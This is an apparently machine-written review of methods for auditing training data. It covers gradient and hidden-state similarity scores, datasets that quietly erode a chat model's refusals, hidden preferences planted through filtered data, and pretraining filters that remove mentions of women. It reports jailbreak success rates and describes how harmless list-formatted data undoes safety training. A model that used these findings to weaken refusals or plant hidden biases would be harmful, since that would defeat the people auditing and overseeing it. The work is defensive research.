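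### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

He and colleagues provide a more direct test because they chose training examples by their similarity to harmful exemplars. They measured similarity using a chat model's hidden states at the last token of each answer, rather than embeddings from a sentence encoder. The exemplars were ten requests for help with illegal activities, each with a harmful answer.

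The entries came from the instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly, after a keyword search had removed anything openly harmful. The researchers trained copies of Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, on 100 entries each. They then sent each copy 520 harmful requests and had another language model rate the answers from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of answers rated 5, which means the model fully helped.

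The rate was 0 before this training. It rose to 13 percent after training on 100 random Alpaca examples and to 71 percent after training on the 100 closest to the exemplars, slightly more than the 66 percent after training on 100 openly harmful examples. On Dolly, the closest examples gave 31.8 percent and random ones 8.2 percent. The effect also carried over to other models. The Alpaca examples that He and colleagues picked using Llama 2 raised the rate for Llama 3 to 57 percent, compared with 26 percent for random examples.

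The score predicted the model's behaviour well on these two datasets but failed on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Training on the 100 problems closest to the exemplars gave an attack success rate of 18.3 percent, compared with 47.3 percent for the 100 farthest and 41 percent for 100 random ones. An auditor who removed the closest problems would have kept the more damaging ones.

### Why lists and sums did the damage

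The closest Alpaca examples contained nothing offensive. The top ones were all lists or bullet points, such as five ways to motivate yourself and four tips for saving money. One listed false beliefs about men, but the prompt had asked for beliefs that aren't true. He and colleagues tested whether the format alone could explain the result.

| 100 Alpaca examples used for training | Attack success rate |
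|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% |
| Random, with the answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Random requests for lists | 39.4% |
| Random maths questions | 56.3% |
| Closest to the illegal-activity exemplars | 71.0% |

The second row is the most informative because rewriting an answer as a list hardly changes its topic. Format accounted for most of the damage but not quite all of it, since the examples chosen by similarity did more damage than lists chosen at random.

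He and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Safety training seems to act mainly on the first few words of an answer, teaching the model to begin refusals with something like "I'm sorry, but". Training on answers that begin with "1." may lead the model to open with a list instead, and once it has started listing steps it is no longer refusing. Training on sums may have a similar effect, since their answers come at once. If this is right, the examples do harm by teaching the model to start answering immediately, whatever the request.

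The researchers also tried ten hate speech exemplars, which is the nearest they came to a bias audit. They compared gradients instead of hidden states and used a contrast set of safe answers. Of the 100 closest Alpaca examples, 32 were maths or unit-conversion questions. One of the top picks asked for the sum of 2 and 6, and another asked for three planets in the solar system. Training on the 100 closest examples gave an attack success rate of 40 percent, compared with 11 percent for the 100 farthest. The ranking was therefore informative, but training on randomly chosen maths questions did at least as much damage. Describing the top-ranked entries only as "close to hate speech" would have badly misled a reader about both their content and their risk.

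These experiments also measure only the model's willingness to answer harmful requests, which is narrower than bias. Most of the 520 requests have nothing to do with social groups, so a model could refuse all of them and still write worse reference letters for women than for men.

### A cluster that needed no exemplars

If format matters this much, an auditor might find the damaging examples without any harmful exemplars. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested this by clustering the hidden states of the Alpaca examples with k-means. The 20 clusters corresponded to different question formats. They trained Llama 2 on 100 random examples from a cluster of list questions. By their measure, this damaged the model's safety 15.7 percent more than training on the 100 examples closest to harmful exemplars. On Dolly, a cluster of similar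 examples did 16.3 percent more damage than the exemplar-matched ones.

Hsiung and colleagues chose list questions because He and colleagues had already found lists at the top of their ranking, so the clustering alone didn't identify the dangerous cluster. Even so, matching examples with harmful text did worse than taking a cluster of lists, which is hard to explain if closeness to harmful content is what matters.

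Hsiung and colleagues have a different explanation from He's. They think a very uniform set of examples makes the model overfit, which erodes its safety training. Their cluster can't show which explanation is right, because its examples were both uniform and lists. The rewriting experiment favours format as the cause, because it used a random mix of subjects, although turning every answer into a list also makes a set more uniform.

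The researchers also varied the data used for safety training. They took a version of Llama 2 without safety training, taught it to follow instructions, and trained it to refuse harmful requests, using refusal examples that were either very similar or very dissimilar to the task it would learn next. The resulting models were about equally safe before learning the task. Afterwards, those trained on dissimilar refusals were safer in all but one of the comparisons. When the larger version of Llama 2 was trained to summarise chat messages, 70 percent of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe with dissimilar refusals and 80 percent with similar ones. So an entry that resembles a safe refusal doesn't necessarily protect the model either.

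### From what a text looks like to what it would change

Cosine similarity between embeddings depends on what the texts are like, but to predict a model's behaviour, an auditor needs to know how training on an entry would change the model. The auditor can estimate that change from gradients.

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the words of the example answer. Write θ for the model's parameters and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on an entry z. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) is the direction in which small changes to the parameters would increase that loss fastest. One training step on z moves the parameters a short distance the other way:

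θ′ = θ − η × ∇ℓ(z)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Now take a harmful exemplar e. For a small step, its new loss is approximately its old loss plus the slope times the distance moved:

ℓ(e; θ′) ≈ ℓ(e; θ) + ∇ℓ(e) · (θ′ − θ)

Substituting the training step for θ′ − θ and rearranging gives

ℓ(e; θ) − ℓ(e; θ′) ≈ η × ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(e)

The left side is how much the loss on the harmful answer falls after training on z. If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, training on z makes the harmful answer more likely, even if z is about an unrelated topic such as planets. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the exemplar's gradient is (2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.01. An entry with the gradient (1, 1) has a dot product of 3 with the exemplar's gradient, so training on that entry lowers the exemplar's loss by about 0.03. An entry with the gradient (-1, 1) has a dot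 product of -1, so training on it raises the loss by about 0.01.

He et al. found that the raw dot product gave short entries higher scores, so they scaled the gradients to length 1. This turns the dot product into a cosine, which keeps the direction of the effect but loses its size. The estimate also holds only for a single small step from the model's current parameters. Real training takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way.

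The algebra also shows what hidden states leave out. In the last layer of a language model, the gradient for one token is the hidden state h combined with the prediction error, p − y, where p lists the probabilities that the model gave to every possible token and y has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. For two tokens, the dot product of these gradients is

(h · h′) × ((p − y) · (p′ − y′))

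The first factor is the similarity of the hidden states. The second measures whether the model's predictions need the same correction on the entry and the exemplar. If the model already predicts an entry's answer almost perfectly, the second factor is close to 0 and training on that entry changes little, however similar the hidden states are. If the second factor is negative, training on the entry pushes the model away from the exemplar, and the push is stronger when the hidden states are more similar. A ranking by hidden states alone could then come out backwards, as it did on GSM8K, although nobody has shown that this was the cause there. He and colleagues got the maths problems in the right order by using gradients and a contrast set. The top 100 gave an attack success rate of 53 percent, compared with 41 percent for random problems and 19 percent for the bottom 100.

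### What the contrast set added

Ranking entries only by their gradient similarity to harmful examples did not reliably identify the harmful data. On Alpaca, the ranking was nearly useless until He and colleagues subtracted each entry's similarity to safe answers. On Dolly, the ranking without that subtraction was backwards, with training on the 100 top-ranked examples giving an attack success rate of 4.9 percent and training on the bottom 100 giving 47.9 percent. With the subtraction, the rates were 53.3 and 17.5 percent.

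The contrast set paired the same requests with safe answers, so the subtraction left mainly the difference between answering and refusing, which the attack success rate measures. Without the contrast set, the rankings probably reflected shared features that had little to do with refusal.

The improvement still varied a lot between training runs. The 53.3 percent on Dolly is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

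### Filtering almost a million examples

In "Follow the Gradient" (October 2026), Reddy and colleagues used gradient similarity on a far larger scale. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular collection for training chat models, against about 43,000 unsafe answers. Comparing full gradients would have taken far too much computation, so they used only gradients from the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and compressed them. Processing the whole collection took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

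They also grouped the unsafe answers into clusters and scored each example against the cluster centroids, instead of averaging all the unsafe answers. They removed the highest-scoring 20 percent of Tulu 3 and called the rest SafeTulu. The table shows how often an automated attack got a harmful answer from models trained on different versions of the data. The attack adds a computer-optimised string of characters to each harmful request.

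| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The judge read each example and rated its safety from 0 to 5. Removing the fifth of the examples that it rated worst barely helped the three small models. SafeTulu did best on every model, and scores on general tests of ability mostly stayed about the same. SafeTulu also had the lowest attack success rate under a second kind of attack, which works towards a harmful request over several turns, though the gains were smaller. For Qwen, that rate fell from 43 to 36 percent.

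These results are some of the best evidence that a similarity score can predict behaviour, because Reddy and colleagues compared removing data by score with removing it at random, and repeated each training run three times. They also scored the data with a small model that wasn't one of the models they trained, so the scores carried over to other models.

These results don't show which part of the method was responsible, because SafeTulu's scores used clusters but no contrast set, while He and colleagues' method used a contrast set but no clusters. The missing contrast set may explain why Reddy and colleagues' filter removed about 40 percent of two subsets built around harmful requests, twice the overall rate. One of the removed entries is a plain refusal to help with illegal pornography. Safe refusals caused similar false alarms in the DATE-LM benchmark. The models still became safer overall,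 but the filter might have worked better if it had kept more refusals.

The effect also depends on how much data is removed. For the small Llama model, attack success fell from 38 percent to 35 percent when Reddy and colleagues removed 5 percent of the data, to 34 percent at 10 percent removal and to 30 percent at 20 percent. When they removed 40 percent, it rose to 39 percent. Filtering with the judge worked best at 10 percent removal, where attack success was 35 percent, and removing more made the model less safe than no filtering.

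The researchers again found harmless-looking patterns in what the filter had removed. In one maths subset, removed examples were 1.71 times as likely as the others to contain an error message from a failed Python program. In another, the filter tended to remove word problems that carry numbers from sentence to sentence and to keep those with explicit algebra. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach the model to comply immediately, much as He and colleagues suggested for lists. They stress that these are only correlations. Nobody has yet tested them by, for example, removing just the error messages and retraining a model.

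### Hidden states can work too

Two other methods go back to hidden states but choose more carefully where to look. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, describe LARF, which uses the layer of the model that most affects refusals. To find it, they slightly strengthened and weakened each layer and counted how often the model refused harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. For Llama 3, it was the 13th layer. At that layer, LARF uses the familiar contrast:

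score(x) = cos(x, centroid of harmful answers) − cos(x, centroid of refusals)

DataShield, from Zhang and colleagues, measures a change instead of a position. Its direction v runs from the average hidden state of refusals to that of harmful answers. The score is

score(x) = (hidden state of the example answer − hidden state of the model's own answer) · v

An example scores high if its answer is more compliant than the one the model would have written. To save time, Zhang and colleagues replace the model's own answer with the hidden state at the end of the request. They based the score on compliance because they saw, inside models trained on harmless data, that the models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more likely to comply with both.

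Zhang and colleagues also ran rival methods in their experiment on removing the top-scoring fifth of the examples. These are the resulting attack success rates on a set of direct harmful requests:

| | Llama 3.1, Alpaca | Llama 3.1, Dolly | Qwen 2.5, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.0% | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| Nothing removed | 61.8% | 80.5% | 61.8% |
| He and colleagues' gradient method | 52.0% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
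| LARF | 39.5% | 50.3% | 34.8% |
| DataShield | 32.5% | 47.0% | 26.8% |

The two hidden-state methods, LARF and DataShield, both outperformed He and colleagues' gradient method here, so gradients aren't essential. All three methods rely on a contrast between answering and refusing, and LARF and DataShield also select a layer where that contrast is strong. The hidden-state methods need less computation too. LARF scored Alpaca in half an hour on one graphics processor, while the gradient method took three hours on four.

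The comparison has no random-removal group, so some of the improvement could have come from training on fewer examples. The inventors of each method also ran their rivals' methods, and the results depend heavily on who ran them. For Llama 3.1, training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that the gradient method ranked highest gave a rate of 11 percent in the LARF study and 28.5 percent in the DataShield study. No study has compared either method with the one behind SafeTulu.

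LARF's gains were also smaller on specialised data. The rate for Llama 3 was 22 percent after LARF was used to remove a fifth of a programming dataset, and 28 percent after random removal. On a maths dataset, the difference was less than one percentage point.

Zhang and colleagues ranked the examples in Dolly with a classifier for unsafe content, which scores each example by its content, and trained Llama 3 on the 1,000 it rated safest. The attack success rate was 67 percent, compared with 37 percent for random examples, 9.5 percent for the 1,000 examples with the lowest LARF scores, and 2 percent for the 1,000 with the lowest DataShield scores. The classifier's ranking carried some information, since the examples it rated least safe gave 83 percent, but its safe ratings had little to do with whether training on those examples was safe.

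Lists were also common among the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked as most damaging to Llama 3.1. Of these, 872 had point-by-point answers, compared with 276 in a typical 1,000. The 1,000 answers were about two and a half times as long as average.

### Can a score give a warning before training?

Auditors usually want to find problems before anyone trains on the data. Reddy and colleagues tested gradient similarity on the insecure code that made models hostile in Betley and colleagues' experiment. They scored 6,000 insecure coding examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how similar their gradients were to the gradients of harmful answers the models gave after training.

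When Reddy and colleagues used a version of the Mistral model already trained on insecure code, an insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5 percent of the time. With a version of Qwen also trained on insecure code, the figure was 60.4 percent. With the original models, before that training, the figures were 43.1 percent for Mistral and 55.2 percent for Qwen, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The gradients could help trace the harmful behaviour to its source once it had appeared, but they would have been almost no use for predicting it.

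The signal also depended on which model wrote the harmful answers. When the trained Qwen model scored the examples against harmful answers from Mistral instead of its own, insecure code scored higher only 24.7 percent of the time, so the ranking was largely reversed. SafeTulu shows that scores from an untouched model can work for a more ordinary loss of safety, but the failure with insecure code suggests such scores may miss harms that look nothing like the data that causes them.

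A small training run is a more direct check. The auditor can train copies of a model on the highest-scoring entries, the lowest-scoring entries and a random sample, then compare how the copies behave. A fourth set, matched to the highest-scoring entries in length and format but not in content, would show whether the score picks out anything besides lists. For a bias audit, the tests should also measure how the copies treat different groups of people, which none of these fine-tuning experiments did.

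## Can a dataset carry a bias that no single entry shows?

A dataset can carry a bias that no single entry shows if thousands of entries share it slightly. An entry's similarity score varies for many harmless reasons, and this variation can easily hide a slight bias. Averaging the scores over the whole dataset can reveal the bias because most of the harmless variation cancels out.

Suppose the scores of clean entries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a bias raises every score in another dataset by 0.01. A random biased entry scores higher than a random clean one only 53 percent of the time. A threshold that flags 1 percent of the clean entries flags 1.3 percent of the biased ones. But the mean of 10,000 scores has a margin of error of about 0.002, so a shift of 0.01 is easy to detect.

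An auditor can detect such a shift from the mean score only with suitable exemplars. A collection of insults would probably not help the auditor find a dataset that favors a particular politician.

Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) that language models can pick up a preference from text another model wrote, even when the text never mentions it. Neither people who inspected the text nor a language model acting as judge could reliably detect the preference.

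### A signature for the whole dataset

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, look for such preferences with ordinary text embeddings. Their datasets contain prompts and a language model's answers. Each dataset has a planted bias towards Catholicism, the UK, New York City, Ronald Reagan or Joseph Stalin, and filters have removed the answers that openly refer to it. The method works as follows:

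1. Compute the embedding of each answer in the dataset.
2. Have a clean model answer the same prompt, and subtract the embedding of its answer.
3. Average these differences over the dataset to get its signature.
4. Compute the cosine between the signature and the embedding of each word in a long list of topics.
5. Correct for words that are close to the signatures of most datasets.

Write φ for the encoder, aᵢ for the dataset's answer to prompt i and cᵢ for the clean model's answer. The signature of a dataset D with n prompts is

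Φ(D) = (1/n) × the sum of (φ(aᵢ) − φ(cᵢ)) over all prompts

and its similarity to a word w is

s(D, w) = cos(Φ(D), φ(w))

If the auditor has several clean models, the average embedding of their answers replaces φ(cᵢ).

The embedding of an answer about volcanoes mostly reflects that subject. The clean model's answer is also about volcanoes, so subtracting its embedding removes most of the subject's effect.

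Suppose an encoder gives each text only two numbers, with the word "religion" at (1, 0), and a dataset has four prompts:

| Prompt | Answer minus clean answer | Cosine with "religion" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.06, 0.50) | 0.12 |
| 2 | (0.01, -0.40) | 0.02 |
| 3 | (0.05, -0.30) | 0.16 |
| 4 | (0.00, 0.20) | 0 |
| Average | (0.03, 0) | 1 |

The average of the differences points straight towards religion, although no single difference points that way. Real differences wouldn't cancel this neatly, but the random part of their average shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of entries. If its typical length is 0.4 in one entry, it is about 0.004 over 10,000, well below the shift of 0.03.

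But averaging doesn't remove consistent differences. If the clean model always writes more formally than the model behind the dataset, the signature will include that difference no matter how many entries there are.

### Words that are close to everything

Some words are hubs, meaning that they are close to the signatures of many datasets, whatever the datasets' bias. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (Nielsen and Hansen, 2023) reports hubs with several sentence encoders, including one closely related to the encoder that Jürß and Liò used. In a collection of newsgroup posts, ten blank texts were each among the ten nearest neighbours of more than 100 other texts.

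Jürß and Liò correct for hubs by subtracting each word's average similarity to a set of reference datasets:

corrected s(D, w) = s(D, w) − the average of s(D′, w) over the reference datasets D′

Suppose "rock" has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the signature and "theology" has 0.25, so "rock" ranks first. Subtracting their averages over the reference datasets, 0.29 and 0.10, gives corrected scores of 0.01 and 0.15, which puts "theology" ahead.

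Other corrections give each candidate its own weight. According to *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025), these work better than recentring the data for searching one kind of data with another, such as images with text.

### How often the method finds the right topic

Jürß and Liò tested 77 datasets from three models: Google's Gemma 3 12B, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. Their main list of topics had 780 terms from Wikidata, a public database, with 60 from each of 13 categories such as cities, religions and foods. They counted a bias as detected if at least one of the 20 closest terms was related to it. They checked every dataset against all five biases, which gave 77 correct pairings and 308 incorrect ones.

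The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages, so the false alarm counts may be off by one. The first column uses the hub correction and the second doesn't, since each version worked best that way.

| | Clean version of the generating model available | Generating model unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pairings detected | 75 of 77 (97%) | 44 of 77 (57%) |
| False alarms | 22 of 308 (7%) | 34 of 308 (11%) |
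| Matthews correlation | 0.83 | 0.46 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether a pairing is correct and whether the method detects it. It is 1 for perfect detection, 0 for detection no better than chance and -1 if every answer is wrong. With TP for correct detections, FP for false alarms, FN for misses and TN for incorrect pairings left alone,

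MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation for the first column is (75 × 286 − 22 × 2) / √(97 × 77 × 308 × 288), or 0.83. A method that never detected anything would score 0 by convention, although it would be right about all 308 incorrect pairings.

When the generating model was unknown, Jürß and Liò subtracted answers from the other two models, which left the unknown model's style in the signature. For example, "plain", "strait" and "aesthetics" were among the 20 closest terms for Gemma datasets with each of the five biases. Those words probably reflect Gemma's style more than what it was biased towards.

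The hub correction raised the Matthews correlation from 0.52 to 0.83 when a clean version of the model was available, but lowered it from 0.46 to 0.37 when the model was unknown. For the unknown model, Jürß and Liò deliberately left its datasets out of the reference set, so the correction could not account for patterns specific to that model. The reference set did include other models' datasets with the same bias, so subtracting their average also removed some of the signal of that bias.

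The test for a related term was fairly loose. "Lutheranism" counted as a match for Catholicism, and for one Gemma dataset biased towards Reagan the only match was "governor". Jürß and Liò had added both terms to a set of patterns from earlier research, though they had also narrowed patterns that matched too much. With a clean version of the model, the remaining errors were mostly mix-ups between Reagan and Stalin, and between New York and the UK. The method therefore seems better at finding a broad category than an exact target.

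The list of topics also helped, because its categories included countries, cities, politicians and religions, which cover all five biases. Replacing it with the 50,000 most common words from an older word-embedding model gave best results of 0.78 with a clean version of the model and 0.34 without one. Neither list is well suited to a bias that isn't about a topic, such as a tendency to flatter the user.

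The same bias also looked different depending on which model generated the data. When measured with averaged word embeddings, the words closest to the UK datasets included "telly", "fella" and "bloke" for GPT-4.1, "Antiques", "Vintage" and "Pub" for Gemma, and "Enjoy", "Celebrate" and "Welcome" for Qwen. An exemplar set built from one model's data might therefore miss the same bias in another's.

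### Limits of the signature

Jürß and Liò caution that their signature shows a topic and not the attitude towards it, so a dataset that argues against Catholicism might have much the same signature as one that favours it. The scores of single entries have the same problem, and averaging doesn't fix it. An auditor checking for bias against social groups could use the signature to choose which group to look at, but would still have to find out how the data treats that group.

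Every dataset in the test was biased throughout, towards a single target. If only 5 percent of the entries carried the bias, the average shift would be one-twentieth as large, and an auditor would need about 400 times as many entries to distinguish it from random variation as reliably. The method also returns the 20 closest terms for any dataset, so an auditor would need to run it on unbiased datasets, which the tests did not include, to learn what an ordinary list looks like.

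Finally, the auditor needs the prompts to collect clean answers to them. A laboratory checking its own chat data would normally have them, but web pages have no prompts, so the method doesn't apply directly to scraped text.

### Predicting behaviour from averaged hidden states

A signature can suggest what a dataset leans towards, but not whether a model trained on it will change. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict that change before training. They run the training examples through the original model and record the hidden state at the last token of each example, in every layer. Averaging over the examples gives one vector h per layer. They then ask the original model test questions, such as who its favourite leader is, and add a multiple of h to its hidden states while it answers:

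new hidden state = original hidden state + α × h

If the model now names Reagan more often, the method predicts that training on the data would have the same effect. The method doesn't change the model's parameters.

The table shows how often Qwen3 14B named the target of each dataset's bias.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
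| UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. The method predicted a rise for both Reagan and New York, but Reagan's rate rose far more than predicted and New York's fell sharply. Training on ordinary data also cut New York's rate, to 0.8 percent, so the planted bias probably didn't cause the fall. A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge detected nothing in any of the four datasets.

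The choice of α may explain part of the New York error. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and looked for the one that brought out the behaviour most strongly while the model still wrote coherently, which favours predictions of a rise. The predictions also depend heavily on α. In one test with four Reagan examples, the predicted rate was 15.6 percent at α = 1, 17.6 percent at α = 2 and 0 at α = 3, where the model's output broke down.

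They also tested whether the method could predict a loss of safety. Qwen3 14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75 percent of attack prompts before training. After training on harmless instructions, the rate was 41.85 percent if the examples discussed safety and 44.85 percent if they didn't. The predictions were 47.25 and 52.10 percent, which are in the right order but too high. For secure and insecure code, the predictions were within three percentage points of the results, but this isn't a demanding test because all the rates were so close together.

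The method takes much less computing time than training. For the panda dataset, it took 449 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. But like gradient similarity and unlike text embeddings, it needs access to a model's internals. The auditor must also know which questions to ask, since a test about favourite leaders won't reveal a preference for pandas. However, the method needs no clean answers for comparison, and it estimates a change in behaviour instead of identifying a topic.

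### Finding a preference without guessing it first

An auditor with access to a model can also search for the preference directly. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the instruction that, when placed before every prompt, makes the model most likely to give the dataset's answers. They tested this on number sequences written by a model told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, the search produced a readable instruction that named the right animal.

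The search also found hidden preferences in datasets that barely changed the models trained on them. Finding a hidden preference in a dataset therefore doesn't show that a model trained on it will pick up that preference.

Other methods look for the preference after training. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one source, then look for a change in its parameters that is nearly the same every time. Changes that help with a particular task should vary more between datasets. Making the shared change larger can then reveal the preference by making the model mention it in answers to unrelated questions.

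Training a model on the dataset and then testing it takes more compute than checking the data alone, but it can expose preferences that a data check misses. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which a hidden preference for a particular token was visible in the trained model but not in any screen run before training. In the main test, the right token was among the top five candidates for all 32 trained models.

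## What happens when entries are removed because of their score?

Removing high-scoring entries changes what a model learns and whose names and words stay in the corpus. Filtering out specialised knowledge can leave a lasting gap in the model's knowledge. Filtering out toxic text has had mixed results, and in some experiments it made later safety training less effective. Word lists and toxicity classifiers tend to remove mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men.

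Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes text from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, because of its cosine similarity to offensive examples. The closest tests, such as the one behind SafeTulu, filtered much smaller fine-tuning datasets. Most of the evidence on pretraining comes from filtering with word lists and classifiers, so it only partly applies to similarity scores.

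According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers use simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful text, such as pages from blocklisted websites or with explicit profanity. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes automated filters for personal data and "not safe for work" content, and planned detectors for individual harms.

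### Toxic text can make a model easier to correct

Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to clean web text, choosing the toxic material by its source without using a filter. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows Perspective API's toxicity ratings, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts.

| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
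|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on some 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model before correction, but less toxic after every correction. However, strong steering damaged its ability to predict ordinary text about twice as much as it damaged the clean model's. Weak steering did little damage, but on a second set of prompts, the 4chan model with weak steering was more toxic than the clean model with strong steering.

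Li and colleagues suggest that a model that rarely sees toxic text represents toxicity along a direction that overlaps with those of other concepts. They measure this overlap as the largest absolute cosine between one concept's direction and any other's. In a toy model, the overlap fell as they added data for a rare concept. If the same holds for toxicity, training on more toxic text should let people steer a model away from toxicity with less effect on other concepts.

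An auditor can't use the 10 percent figure to decide how much to keep. A similarity filter applied to web text would remove a different mixture, including condemnations and quotations, and the best share to keep may differ in larger models.

### Training on only the safest text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a filter that comes closer to a similarity score. They fine-tuned an embedding model to rate the danger of a text from 0 to 5, had a language model rate it too, and kept the higher rating. But they trained the embedding model on labelled examples, whereas plain cosine similarity to exemplars involves no such training.

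Researchers pretrained models on different selections of text and taught them to refuse harmful requests. They then trained the models on school maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals, and measured the attack success rate.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus safer rewrites of text rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
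| The same, plus refusals based on text rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. The five-point increase is modest, however, and keeping only text rated 0 is a very strict filter. Removing just the worst text might have had a different effect.

A more accurate filter might not solve the problem either. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects in which they knew exactly which sentences were harmful, without a word list, classifier or embeddings. They counted a sentence as harmless if it said that a drug causes heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects, but as harmful if it started from heart failure and named a drug to cause it.

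Researchers removed every harmful sentence, trained a small model on the rest and taught it to refuse harmful questions. When an attacker wrote the first words of the answer, the model still gave harmful information 30.6 percent of the time. After further training on harmless data, it did so 43.2 percent of the time. It had apparently learned to reverse the facts left in its training data. A better similarity score wouldn't have helped, because the filtering already had no errors. Removing every sentence about a dangerous effect nearly eliminated these failures, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent.

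### Why filtering works better for knowledge than for toxicity

Filtering has worked much better against specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models that knew little about biology relevant to weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the pretraining text for documents containing at least two of them. Their stricter version removed every match, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The other version used a classifier to keep harmless matches in the data for the final stage of training.

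The filtered models did far worse on questions about the removed subject but kept their general abilities. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about the subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that the contrast with toxicity comes from the difference between knowledge and propensities. On this account, propensities such as toxicity and a willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on precise facts. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words and quarrels. Precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, and without those documents the model has little from which to work them out. The hypothesis fits their tests of Maini and colleagues' models, in which filtering toxic and harmful text did not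 consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning attacks.

In the artificial drug world, the model recovered the missing knowledge from closely related facts, so a knowledge filter probably has to remove those facts as well.

Rathi and Radford (2026) offer a further reason in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used a classifier to remove individual medical tokens from pretraining text, trained a model on the rest, and then taught it to refuse medical questions. It refused about twice as many of these questions as a model trained on unfiltered text, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. Rathi and Radford think this is because the model only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxicity filtering doesn't make words unfamiliar in this way, because the words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless ones.

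If these explanations are right, similarity scores may work better for removing knowledge than for removing toxicity, because encoders capture a text's subject better than its stance. Nobody has tested this directly.

### Whose names disappear

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training datasets and found eight kinds of filtering strategy. Recent reports tended to describe their filtering only vaguely. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention filtering for harm at all.

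They then tested seven filters on five samples of English web pages, each containing about 128,000 mentions of people. Software picked out people's names, matched them to Wikipedia pages and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata. The table shows the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

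| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
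| Resemblance to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

All five harm filters had their highest removal rate for a group of women, and for four of them that group was Western women. The difference was negligible with Perspective API, but profanity-check removed mentions of Western women at four times the rate of mentions of Western men.

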